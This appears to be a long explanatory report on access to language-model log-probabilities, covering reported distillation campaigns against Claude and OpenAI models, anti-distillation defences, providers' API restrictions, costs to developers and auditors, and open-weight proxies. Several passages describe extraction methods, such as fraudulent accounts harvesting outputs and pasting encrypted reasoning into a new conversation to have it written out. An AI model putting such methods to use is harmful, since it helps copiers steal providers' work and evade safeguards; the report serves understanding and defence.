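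A copier might combine distillation with recovery of the last layer. *Clone What You Can't Steal* (Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues, 2025), cited in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), covers such replication "via Logit Leakage and Distillation". The last layer holds little of a large model's ability, so distillation has to reproduce everything before it. A top-20 list without logit bias also exposes too few logits to recover the last layer. A successful clone of a small model with exposed logits would therefore be weak evidence about the risk to a current commercial model.

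### What copiers have reportedly taken

Anthropic published the most detailed account of large-scale copying on 23 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
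| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

All of this is available as text. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which produces a training signal without log-probabilities. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the three campaigns collected about 16 billion tokens, more than the smaller Samsung experiment used.

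The later reports focus on hidden reasoning. On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign that had begun at a low volume in July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, over 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked similar prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI's service gives customers the model's reasoning in encrypted form so they can send it back with the next request. Some operators copied the encrypted text into another conversation and asked the model there to write it out.

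OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). It also didn't say how often the extraction worked (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

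According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic said on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens that copiers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100. Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of less than 0.1%. If that rate is per request, up to 1,000 in every million legitimate requests could still trigger the safeguards.

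*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI followed with on 20 November, reports that attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI measured all these rates in its own automated tests.

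Anthropic's February post doesn't mention log-probabilities, and neither do the accounts of the later statements published by The Tribune, The Straits Times and OKDIARIO. These omissions show that companies whose business depends on preventing copying regard other material as the main target. Copiers may still want log-probabilities, but they can take only what an API returns.

### How much hidden reasoning adds

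OpenAI also tested how much someone copying a model gains from its exact reasoning. It trained two student models, both starting from the same pretrained model, on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and the other on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer normally sees.

After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better. Both students then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. After that, the student with the exact traces did better only when it could use the most computation tested, and the other did better with less. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI still sees the results as a reason to protect reasoning.

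The result suggests that a student can learn a great deal from visible text. OpenAI compared only two students, and it would have been useful to include a third trained on the visible text and its top 20 log-probabilities.

### What withholding log-probabilities achieves

There is a reasonable case for withholding log-probabilities. With the simple correction, 20 values per position gave most of the benefit of the full distribution in the Samsung experiment, and a copier pays nothing extra for them if they come with the reply. They could also make copying harder to detect, because a copier that learns more from each reply can send fewer requests, and Anthropic recognises campaigns partly by their volume and repetition.

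On the other hand, the people running the reported campaigns collected millions of replies and apparently considered them worth the effort. Just Security, a law and policy forum, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as attributing part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to distillation from American ones. If text alone is enough to teach a student model coding and tool use, withholding log-probabilities makes copying somewhat less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

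The second view fits reasoning models better, because their most valuable output is the trace, and the log-probabilities of the answer add little to it. For models that reply without reasoning, a top-20 list probably helps a copier, though the gain in the larger Samsung experiment was only a few points even with the full distribution. The case for withholding is strongest for prompt log-probabilities, which let a copier score any text and train a student model on its own mistakes. A provider could offer the top few log-probabilities for generated text but withhold those for prompts, or offer prompt log-probabilities only to customers whose identity it has verified.

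### Defences that alter the output

A provider can also try to make the text itself less useful for training. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful to copiers without harming legitimate customers, though published methods show that this is hard to do.

Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's next-token probabilities to favour tokens that would harm a student. It uses a stand-in student to estimate which tokens those are, but the provider doesn't know what kind of model the copier will train. Defensive output generation, or DOGe, fine-tunes the teacher's last layer for the same purpose. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) shows what these methods can do to a reasoning trace. One trace altered by antidistillation sampling contains the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". DOGe's traces look more plausible but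 are very hard to follow. A copier who notices the damage can filter those traces out.

Hartman and colleagues therefore alter fewer tokens. They prove that if a provider adds random noise to the logits at *k* positions, and the squared size of the noise averages *σ*² at each, the expected divergence from the original distribution is at most

$$k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

Changing 10 positions instead of 100 lowers this limit by a factor of ten. But noise works poorly in practice, because a large amount produces words that don't fit their neighbours and a small amount often leaves the chosen token unchanged.

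Their own method, TraceGuard, searches for words that typically mark a change of direction, as in "Wait, I made a mistake", and alters the whole sentences that contain them. Earlier research had found that such sentences have an unusually large influence on the final answer. Students learned less from the altered traces than from the originals, and the method needs no stand-in student. However, a person reading a trace to check the model's work may want those sentences, because they show where the reasoning was uncertain.

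*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also addresses how to keep the output useful. Providers can show only a summary instead of an altered trace, but Hartman and colleagues warn that summaries can misstate the original reasoning or leave out important steps. All these methods leave the final answer intact for customers, so a copier can still train on it.

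Defences that change the next-token probabilities are hard to combine with log-probability access. If the API reports the altered probabilities, users can rely on them less to estimate confidence or detect a change of model. If it reports the original ones, a token that the defence forced into the text may be noticeable because its log-probability is low, and the copier can remove it or train on the original distribution instead.

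## What providers have restricted and who bears the cost

A provider that doesn't want to alter its outputs can stop returning log-probabilities instead. OpenAI and Google have done this for many of their newest models. They first restricted access in 2024, in response to the extraction attack on the last layer. They gave little or no explanation for the later restrictions, and developers often learned of them when their programs stopped working.

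### OpenAI's changes since 2023

In early 2023, Hu and Levy could get log-probabilities for whole sentences from OpenAI's older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, but not from the newer ChatGPT or GPT-4. OpenAI later added log-probabilities to its chat API, but only for text the model generates.

In March 2024, OpenAI stopped including the user's logit bias in the log-probabilities its API returns. Including it had let users recover the log-probabilities of hidden tokens. The bias now has no effect on which tokens appear among the returned alternatives. OpenAI emailed some customers about the change but apparently made no general announcement.

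Users can't get around the change by using a bias of 100 to force the model to write the hidden token. The API does report the log-probability of the chosen token, but it gives -9999.0 if that token is outside the top 20. A commenter in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suspects that OpenAI calculates the reported values separately from those it uses for sampling, partly to hide low-ranked tokens. This is a guess about OpenAI's method and intent, though it fits the behaviour.

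The next restriction came with reasoning models. According to the same commenter, these have returned no log-probabilities since o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. GPT-5 didn't return them either, nor did gpt-5-chat, a variant that answers without reasoning.

Log-probabilities partly came back with GPT-5.1, as long as the user turned reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, developers found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but the other three produced a server error when a request asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

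A user who gets only the log-probability of each chosen token can still calculate an answer's sequence score. If there are only two possible labels, the user can also easily estimate the other label's probability. But one log-probability per token isn't enough to calculate an expected grade.

The errors also left developers unsure whether OpenAI had changed its policy. The API has one error message for customers who lack permission to request log-probabilities and another for models that don't support them. The developers in the thread instead got a general server error with a suggestion to try again. For GPT-5.2, this error appeared after the same request had worked for some time.

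OpenAI documented the restriction more clearly for GPT-6. The 3 September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable model, does not support log-probabilities or custom values for temperature or top_p. (Top_p limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen total probability.) The entry gives no reason for these restrictions.

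### Google's changes

Google's early history is harder to date because much of the evidence comes from forum posts. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer wanted a confidence score for particular fields in a JSON record but could find only the average log-probability of the whole reply. The tests by Alves and Vermeersch showed that this average is a poor substitute for field-level scores.

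The developer then found that Gemini 1.5 Flash could return a value for each token, but after three calls the API rejected further requests because the account had reached a daily limit on requests with log-probabilities. Another user got an error from that model and three others. A third got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash but also ran into the quota. Judging by the models named, the posts probably date from late 2024 and early 2025.

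On 16 July 2025, Google officially introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, with up to 20 alternatives for each token. Dong told developers that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box." Users report that the feature also worked for a few months through the Gemini API, a simpler service that needs only an API key.

This access ended 100 days later, on 24 October 2025, when the Gemini API began rejecting requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 models, according to users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*. Code that had worked the day before failed, and nobody in the thread could find an announcement. One user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still returned log-probabilities through Vertex AI, which required a Google Cloud project and a different way of signing in.

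In 2026, Vertex AI stopped returning log-probabilities for newer models too. A developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that requests for them began failing overnight on the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another user reports that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning them. But a later thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as still working, so that failure may have been temporary or limited to some accounts.

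The developer who started the later thread asked Google whether this was a bug or a deliberate decision. The reply was that the API was "WAI" (working as intended) and no longer returned log-probabilities for 3.X models. It gave no reason and didn't answer the developer's question about whether the feature would return.

Users can also lose access to log-probabilities when they move to a newer interface. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, a developer reports that Google's older interface has log-probability settings when used with Vertex AI, but its newer Interactions API does not.

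### What current models return

OpenAI's customers control how much a model reasons with a setting called reasoning effort, and the value "none" turns reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities when they use any value other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can return log-probabilities when reasoning is off.

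OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 says users can turn reasoning off but doesn't mention log-probabilities. The company's guide to reasoning models recommends starting with GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning tasks and says this model doesn't accept "none" as a reasoning effort setting.

| Model | Log-probabilities for generated text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Yes | Tests by researchers and users |
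| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Unclear, but plausible with reasoning off | OpenAI allows "none" but doesn't mention log-probabilities |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Direct statement by OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Follows from the rules in the guide by OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Probably, with reasoning off | The same guide implies it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Probably not | OpenAI doesn't let users turn reasoning off |
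| Gemini 2.5 | Yes on Vertex AI, with one report to the contrary | Guide by Dong and user reports |
| Gemini 3 and later 3.X models | No | Reply on Google's developer forum |

OpenAI has also begun selling probabilities in another form through its Decisions API, which became generally available on 22 October 2026. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna and answers questions whose possible answers the developer sets in advance. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) describes three kinds of answer. A "predicate" is the probability that a statement is true, a "choice" is one option from a list, and a "score" is a position on a scale.

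TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Decisions API* gives the example of a photo of a possibly damaged product, for which the API might return 0.92. The developer's program could then send any item above a chosen threshold to a person. The API's scores are expected grades, calculated as in G-EVAL. The service therefore replaces log-probabilities for classification and grading, but it can't show how likely a model was to write a particular sentence.

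Access varies among other providers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues got log-probabilities from fewer than a quarter of the working OpenRouter endpoints they found. Anthropic did not offer logit bias in 2024, so it had no such feature to restrict.

### Security, engineering and commercial reasons

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 in response to an attack that Carlini and colleagues had disclosed to them. OpenAI made a narrow change that hid the effect of logit bias on the returned values but left the most likely tokens and their log-probabilities available.

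For reasoning models, the only official statement in the forum threads is the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," which gives no reason for the restriction.

An engineering explanation fits much of what OpenAI has done. After a chain of reasoning, customers can easily mistake the answer's log-probability for the model's overall confidence. OpenAI withdrew temperature and top_p from Astra at the same time as log-probabilities, although neither setting returns probabilities. All three settings let users inspect or adjust individual token choices, which makes less sense after thousands of hidden tokens. OpenAI also seems willing to return log-probabilities from several GPT-6 models when reasoning is off.

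Security could explain the same pattern. A model usually performs best with reasoning on, so a company worried about copying would restrict that mode first. Log-probabilities for the reasoning would also help reveal text that OpenAI hides. But that is a reason to withhold them only for the hidden reasoning, since log-probabilities for the visible answer would help a copier much less.

Two user reports count against a purely technical explanation. OpenAI's gpt-5-chat returned no log-probabilities even though it isn't a reasoning model, and Google's Gemini 3 previews returned them at first and then stopped. Google could produce the numbers for those models, so it must have had another reason to withdraw them, such as security, the cost of supporting the feature or a wish to simplify the product.

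A company might also withhold log-probabilities to sell them separately. OpenAI previewed the Decisions API less than four weeks after it released Astra without log-probabilities. However, GPT-6 Luna costs the same per input token through the Decisions API as through the ordinary API, which probably still returns log-probabilities for that model. OpenAI therefore gains little from pushing Luna's users towards the new service.

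The 2024 changes were clearly made for security, and hidden reasoning probably explains a good part of OpenAI's later changes. There is too little evidence about Google's withdrawals to favour any explanation.

### Developers

The immediate burden on developers is repairing programs that used to run. A user in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, who had relied on Gemini's log-probabilities in several projects for almost a year, called access "very, very inconsistent". In that time, access had disappeared and returned, moved to Vertex AI, worked on both services and then disappeared again from one of them. A new version of Google's software package had also changed how to request log-probabilities.

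A developer can avoid some of this by staying with an older model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are still on OpenAI's list of models, and GPT-4.1 returns log-probabilities even with structured output, which GPT-5.1 failed to do. But the developer gives up more than a year of improvements and depends on a model that OpenAI may retire. The same list gives shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for the chat versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3.

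Developers using newer models must choose between reasoning and log-probabilities, except with GPT-6.1 Sol and the Astra models, which don't offer the choice. Giving up reasoning may matter little for sorting support messages, since OpenAI lists classification among the common uses of models with reasoning turned off. On hard questions, the developer would lose accuracy to gain a confidence score.

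Sampling several answers still works on those models. GPT-6.1 Sol's prices match those in the earlier comparison of sampling costs, where ten samples cost ten times as much as one reasoned answer. Customers pay the difference to OpenAI, so the best substitute for the missing log-probabilities increases its revenue. But the loss of log-probabilities causes only part of this expense, because they are often a poor guide to whether a reasoned answer is right.

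The Decisions API is far cheaper for tasks it supports. Input costs $0.10 per million tokens and output is free, so 10,000 questions of 200 tokens cost $0.20 in total. A developer could also use it to check a stronger model by sending Luna a question with Astra's answer and asking whether the answer is correct. This resembles P(True), except that the judge is a weaker model and may miss mistakes that only a model as capable as Astra would notice.

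Developers who want quick automated decisions also have other suppliers. Mynavi News reports that TypeSafe released Jev, a model for this purpose, a month before OpenAI's beta, and that Perplexity and Cloudflare have their own models. Two versions of Jev ranked first and second among decision models on OpenRouter in the week to 21 October. A provider that withholds log-probabilities can lose customers, at least for classification.

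### Researchers and auditors

Researchers are less able to switch models, because a study of a particular model needs that model. One researcher was testing whether an OpenAI model could guess traits such as gender from a person's essays. The code used logit bias to get all the permitted labels into the returned list, and it suddenly broke in March 2024. The researcher had heard of no real attempts to steal a model's weights, and complained that the change seemed mainly to make some research much harder.

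The project could continue because the few most likely tokens almost always included the labels. The only harm was lost time and rewritten code. Restrictions do more harm to studies that score text supplied by the researcher. For example, nobody can repeat Hu and Levy's direct measurements on a model that returns log-probabilities only for its own output.

How much auditors lose without log-probabilities depends on what they measure. The bias audit by Tamkin and colleagues had 1,890 prompts for each racial group. Suppose an outsider can see only text and samples one answer per prompt at a temperature of 1. If the chance of a "yes" is 0.95 for one group and 0.98 for another, the difference between the groups would be about five times its standard error. Auditors can therefore compare group averages without log-probabilities, although they learn little about individual prompts from one answer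 each.

A contamination test like the one by Oren and colleagues, which scores very long supplied texts, has no such substitute. If an API returns no prompt log-probabilities, only the developer, which benefits from a high benchmark score, can run the test.

It is harder to check whether the service has changed on GPT-6 Astra. Astra doesn't provide the log-probabilities that log-probability tracking needs, and it doesn't let users set the temperature close to 0, which the cheap text-only method, B3IT, requires. Auditors can still compare whole replies or benchmark scores, but these methods cost far more, and OpenAI adds to the bill by charging for hidden reasoning tokens as output.

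Auditors could ask the provider instead, but the provider can refuse, and Chauvin and colleagues had little success when they asked. OpenAI cooperated with Carlini and colleagues but asked them to keep the widths of two models private. The request may have been sensible, but it shows that a company that permits research may ask the researchers to withhold some of their findings from the public.

### Who keeps access inside the companies

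Removing log-probabilities from an API doesn't remove them from the model, so the developer's own staff can record as many as they need.

Companies have used their own access to log-probabilities to publish research that outsiders couldn't check. When OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it didn't give customers GPT-4's log-probabilities, so independent researchers had to take the report's calibration figures on trust. Kadavath and colleagues' work on P(True) likewise used Anthropic's own models.

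These papers have been widely useful, including to the companies' critics. But each company decides which models to measure and which results to publish. It also keeps the benefits of log-probabilities for its own work, such as training small models on the full distributions of large ones.

Providers lose some customers and receive complaints when they restrict log-probabilities, but they also get most of the benefit if the restriction makes copying harder. Developers, researchers and auditors bear most of the other losses. People who rely on a bank's or a hospital's automated decisions may also be harmed if a doubtful answer no longer reaches a human reviewer. Nobody has added up these losses, so a provider can easily overlook them when deciding what an API should return.

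## Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers who can't get a closed model's log-probabilities can download an open-weight model and compute every probability themselves. They lose little if their question is about language models in general or about that open model. Psychologists who study reading times, for example, get better results from small open models.

Other users want the open model as a proxy, using its probabilities to estimate something about a closed model. This works only if the two models agree on whatever the user needs to know. For confidence scores, the proxy has to rank the closed model's answers well, and if the user relies on a fixed threshold, it also has to be calibrated to those answers. Estimating the probability the closed model gives a particular sentence is much harder, because the two models' distributions have to be nearly the same.

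A user can check the ranking and the calibration with text alone, by asking the closed model questions with known answers. Checking the distributions requires the log-probabilities that the provider withholds.

### Borrowed confidence

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tested proxies for confidence on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. They had GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each question and state a confidence. They then gave the same question to the open-weight Llama 2 70B and took the probability of the answer that Llama chose. These are the AUROCs for telling the closed models' right answers from their wrong ones:

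| Closed model | Its stated confidence | Llama 2's probability | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |

The proxy alone was hardly better than GPT-4's stated confidence, but combining the two worked well. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions, and Llama's probabilities broke the ties. Suppose GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers, and Llama's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. A weighted average that gives Llama a weight of only 0.1% comes to 0.8999 and 0.8995, so the first answer ranks higher. This weight raised GPT-4's AUROC to 0.692, nearly as high as the best weight did.

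The proxy score ignores the closed model's answer. If GPT-4 chooses B and Llama chooses C with a probability of 0.8, GPT-4's answer gets a score of 0.8. The method still works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Shrivastava and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between the questions that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered correctly, compared with 0.19 for the smaller Llama 2 13B.

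Probabilities from a stand-in model are likely still worse than those from the model that wrote the answer. Llama 2's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.738 for its own answers, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the same test on GPT-4.

A proxy can also score the answer the closed model gave. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, ran a second model over the first model's answer in a single pass and measured the second model's perplexity. On MMLU, this perplexity distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The gain was largest when the first model was confidently wrong. With OLMo 7B answering and Qwen2.5 7B checking, the AUROC rose from 0.503 to 0.896.

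The results on TriviaQA were mixed. When Llama 3 8B answered and Qwen2.5 7B checked, Llama's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885 and Qwen's had 0.772. All the models were open and had at most 8 billion parameters. In the results that Gorbett and Jana highlight, the checking model was always more accurate than the answering model. An open model checking a leading closed one would usually be less accurate, and might give a low probability to a correct answer it couldn't have produced itself. But a weaker checker may still help. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which comparing a model's answers with a weaker model's added useful information.

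A stronger proxy may instead share the closed model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It found substantial agreement, which was higher for more accurate models. If a proxy gives the closed model's wrong answer a high probability, the user gets no warning of the error.

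Some developers train a separate model for the purpose instead. *Pinocchio* (2026) introduces a family of models that take only a question and an answer and estimate, in one pass, whether the answer is correct. Training them requires graded answers but no log-probabilities from the closed model.

### Detecting machine-written text

Someone checking whether a program wrote an essay usually doesn't know which model to suspect, so they normally use a stand-in. The detector uses this stand-in to measure how likely each word is, because people tend to choose unlikely words more often than programs do.

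Low perplexity alone is a poor test, because some subjects are easier to predict than others. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, therefore compare a text's log-probability with the value that the scoring model would expect at those positions:

$$d = \frac{\ln p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The method computes the average log-probability and the variance at each position, as Min-K%++ does. It sums the averages to get *μ* and takes the square root of the summed variances to get *σ*.

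Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and at every position the scoring model assigns probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 to three possible tokens. The log-probability per token has a mean of -0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.80, so *μ* is -44 and *σ* is 8 for the whole text. If a writer picks the most likely token 97 times and the second most likely 3 times, the text has a log-probability of -20.3 and *d* is 3.0. If a writer instead picks the three tokens 87, 11 and 2 times, the log-probability is -44.3 and *d* is about 0. Bao and colleagues found that machine-written texts typically score around 3 and human-written texts around 0.

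The formula also implies that text sampled from the scoring model's own unadjusted probabilities would score 0 on average. The detector therefore probably depends on settings that favour likely tokens, such as a low temperature or a limit on how many tokens the software can choose from.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) corrects for predictable subjects in a similar way. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first.

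Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.989 on five open models when the model that wrote a text also scored it. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, with small open models as stand-ins, the average was 0.934. It caught 80% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag 100 of them.

A closed model could do the scoring instead, but *μ* and *σ* require the full distribution at each position, and an API returns only a few values. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Glimpse*, fill in the rest by guessing how quickly the probabilities fall. This is easier than it sounds, because the formula doesn't need to know which token has which probability. In the simplest version, every probability after the last known one, $p_K$, is a fixed fraction *λ* of the one before:

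$$p(k) = p_K\,\lambda^{k-K} \quad \text{for } k > K$$

The method chooses *λ* so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If the API returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probabilities of the remaining tokens must add up to 0.2, so *λ* is two thirds and the next probabilities are 0.067, 0.044 and 0.030.

The table shows the average AUROC on texts by ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

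| Model that scores the text | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.746 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.787 |
| GPT-J with GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.906 |
| GPT-3.5, using Glimpse | 0.954 |
| GPT-4, using Glimpse | 0.955 |

Part of the gain came from the guessed values. In a separate comparison, setting them all to zero lowered GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.963 to 0.931. The closed models also worked well on text from other companies' models, so they too were stand-ins. Among the open models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo beat two much more capable successors even though they date from 2021, so a model's ability is a poor guide to how well it will work as a stand-in.

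Glimpse needs prompt log-probabilities because the detector scores text that somebody else wrote. The newest closed models mostly don't return these, so detectors have to use open models or old closed ones.

### How well probabilities agree

Detection requires only a broad similarity between models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured a closer kind of agreement among 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, each asking whether a statement about a passage is true. For each question, they calculated a model's log-odds, the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. They measured agreement between two models by *r*², the share of the variation in one model's log-odds explained by a linear fit to the other's.

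The median *r*² over all pairs of models was 0.718, and the highest for models from different families was 0.852, between Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. But much of this agreement arises because both models lean towards the right answer. The median fell to 0.498 on questions where the right answer was "true", 0.407 where it was "false", and about 0.2 on questions that both models got right. A proxy can therefore help to separate right answers from wrong ones and still give little idea of how confident the closed model was in any particular right answer.

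Agreement also varied with the task. The median was 0.224 on WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model fills a gap in a sentence.

The two models' probabilities can differ even when *r*² is 1. If the closed model's log-odds were always three times the proxy's, *r*² would be 1, but a probability of 0.73 from the proxy would correspond to 0.95 from the closed model. A threshold that suits one model could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

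The models agreed less in their explanations than in their answers, so two models can give the same answer because of different sentences in the prompt. Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and measured how much the log-odds changed. The median *r*² between two models' results was 0.451, and it fell to 0.168 when they removed single words instead. Random noise can't explain the low agreement, because repeated measurements agreed at 0.913 or better.

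A proxy's own results sometimes indicate when to trust it. On the third of questions where one passage sentence strongly supported Qwen2.5 14B's answer, the model identified the sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing. On the other questions, it did so 47% of the time.

Similar internals are unreliable evidence that one model can stand in for another. Attention weights, which are available only for open models, agreed at a median of 0.904 among the open models, but they barely predicted which sentences affected another model's answer (median 0.002).

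The researchers left out Claude and GPT-5 because neither returns log-probabilities. So nobody outside the companies can tell whether the agreement found with GPT-4o extends to models like these, for which researchers most need a proxy.

The method that measures confidence best on an open model may not be the best on a closed one either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) ranked methods by how well they predicted whether a model would click in the wrong place on a screen. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.705 between pairs of open-model tests, but only 0.08 between open models and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the comparison with closed models covered only eight methods, while the one among open models covered 27.

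### A small gap in ability

Open models have become much better substitutes for closed ones in ordinary use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. In May 2026, it reported that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

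Other measures find a gap several months longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models in July on cybersecurity tasks only. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them; through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the general gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show.

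None of these figures measures whether two models' probabilities agree. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly would get the same benchmark score whether they missed the same 20 questions or 20 different ones. Their scores would also match if they got the same questions right but one gave its answers a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.60.

Post-training is one source of such differences because it tends to concentrate probability on one token. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that different stages of training aim at different, possibly conflicting, distributions. If the prompt asks for a European capital, a base model might divide its probability among thirty cities, while its chat version might give "Paris" a probability of 0.98, even though both have learned the same facts.

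*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) scored the same 10,000 pieces of text with 1,018 open models and estimated how far apart their distributions were. The base version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model was 0.36 bits per byte from its own chat version and 1.36 from the nearest model by another developer, a version of Mistral 7B. The estimates rest on an approximation that may be rough at such distances, but one would expect a base model to be closer to its own chat version than to another developer's model.

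### The cost of running an open model

Many of these experiments used models that fit on a single chip. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 25 chips cost $1,200 a day. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces the number of chips to seven, but it changes the probabilities the researcher wants to measure.

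Even well-resourced researchers can lack the computing power to run large open-weight models themselves. Chlenski and colleagues work at Meta, which makes the Llama models, but for this reason they used hosted versions of the 70-billion-parameter ones.

Using a hosted model avoids the hardware cost but makes the user dependent on an API again. Some services return log-probabilities, and *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names DeepSeek's own API as one. Most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues found on OpenRouter did not return them, and some hosts alter the models they serve. Chauvin asks hosts to return log-probabilities for open-weight models in particular, because anyone can download these models and so has no need to steal them.

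Differences in tokenizer between a proxy and the model it stands in for cause less trouble than differences in training. As in distillation, the user can't match the two models' probabilities token by token, but the proxy can still compute the probability of a whole answer.

### Questions a stand-in can't settle

A novelist can't use an open-weight model to find out whether a closed model was trained on her book. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, but that is evidence only about Llama's training data. Even if an open model and a closed model agreed closely on every text that anyone had compared, the closed model's developer might still have added one more novel to its training data. The clearest trace would be in the closed model's probabilities for that novel, which the open model can't supply.

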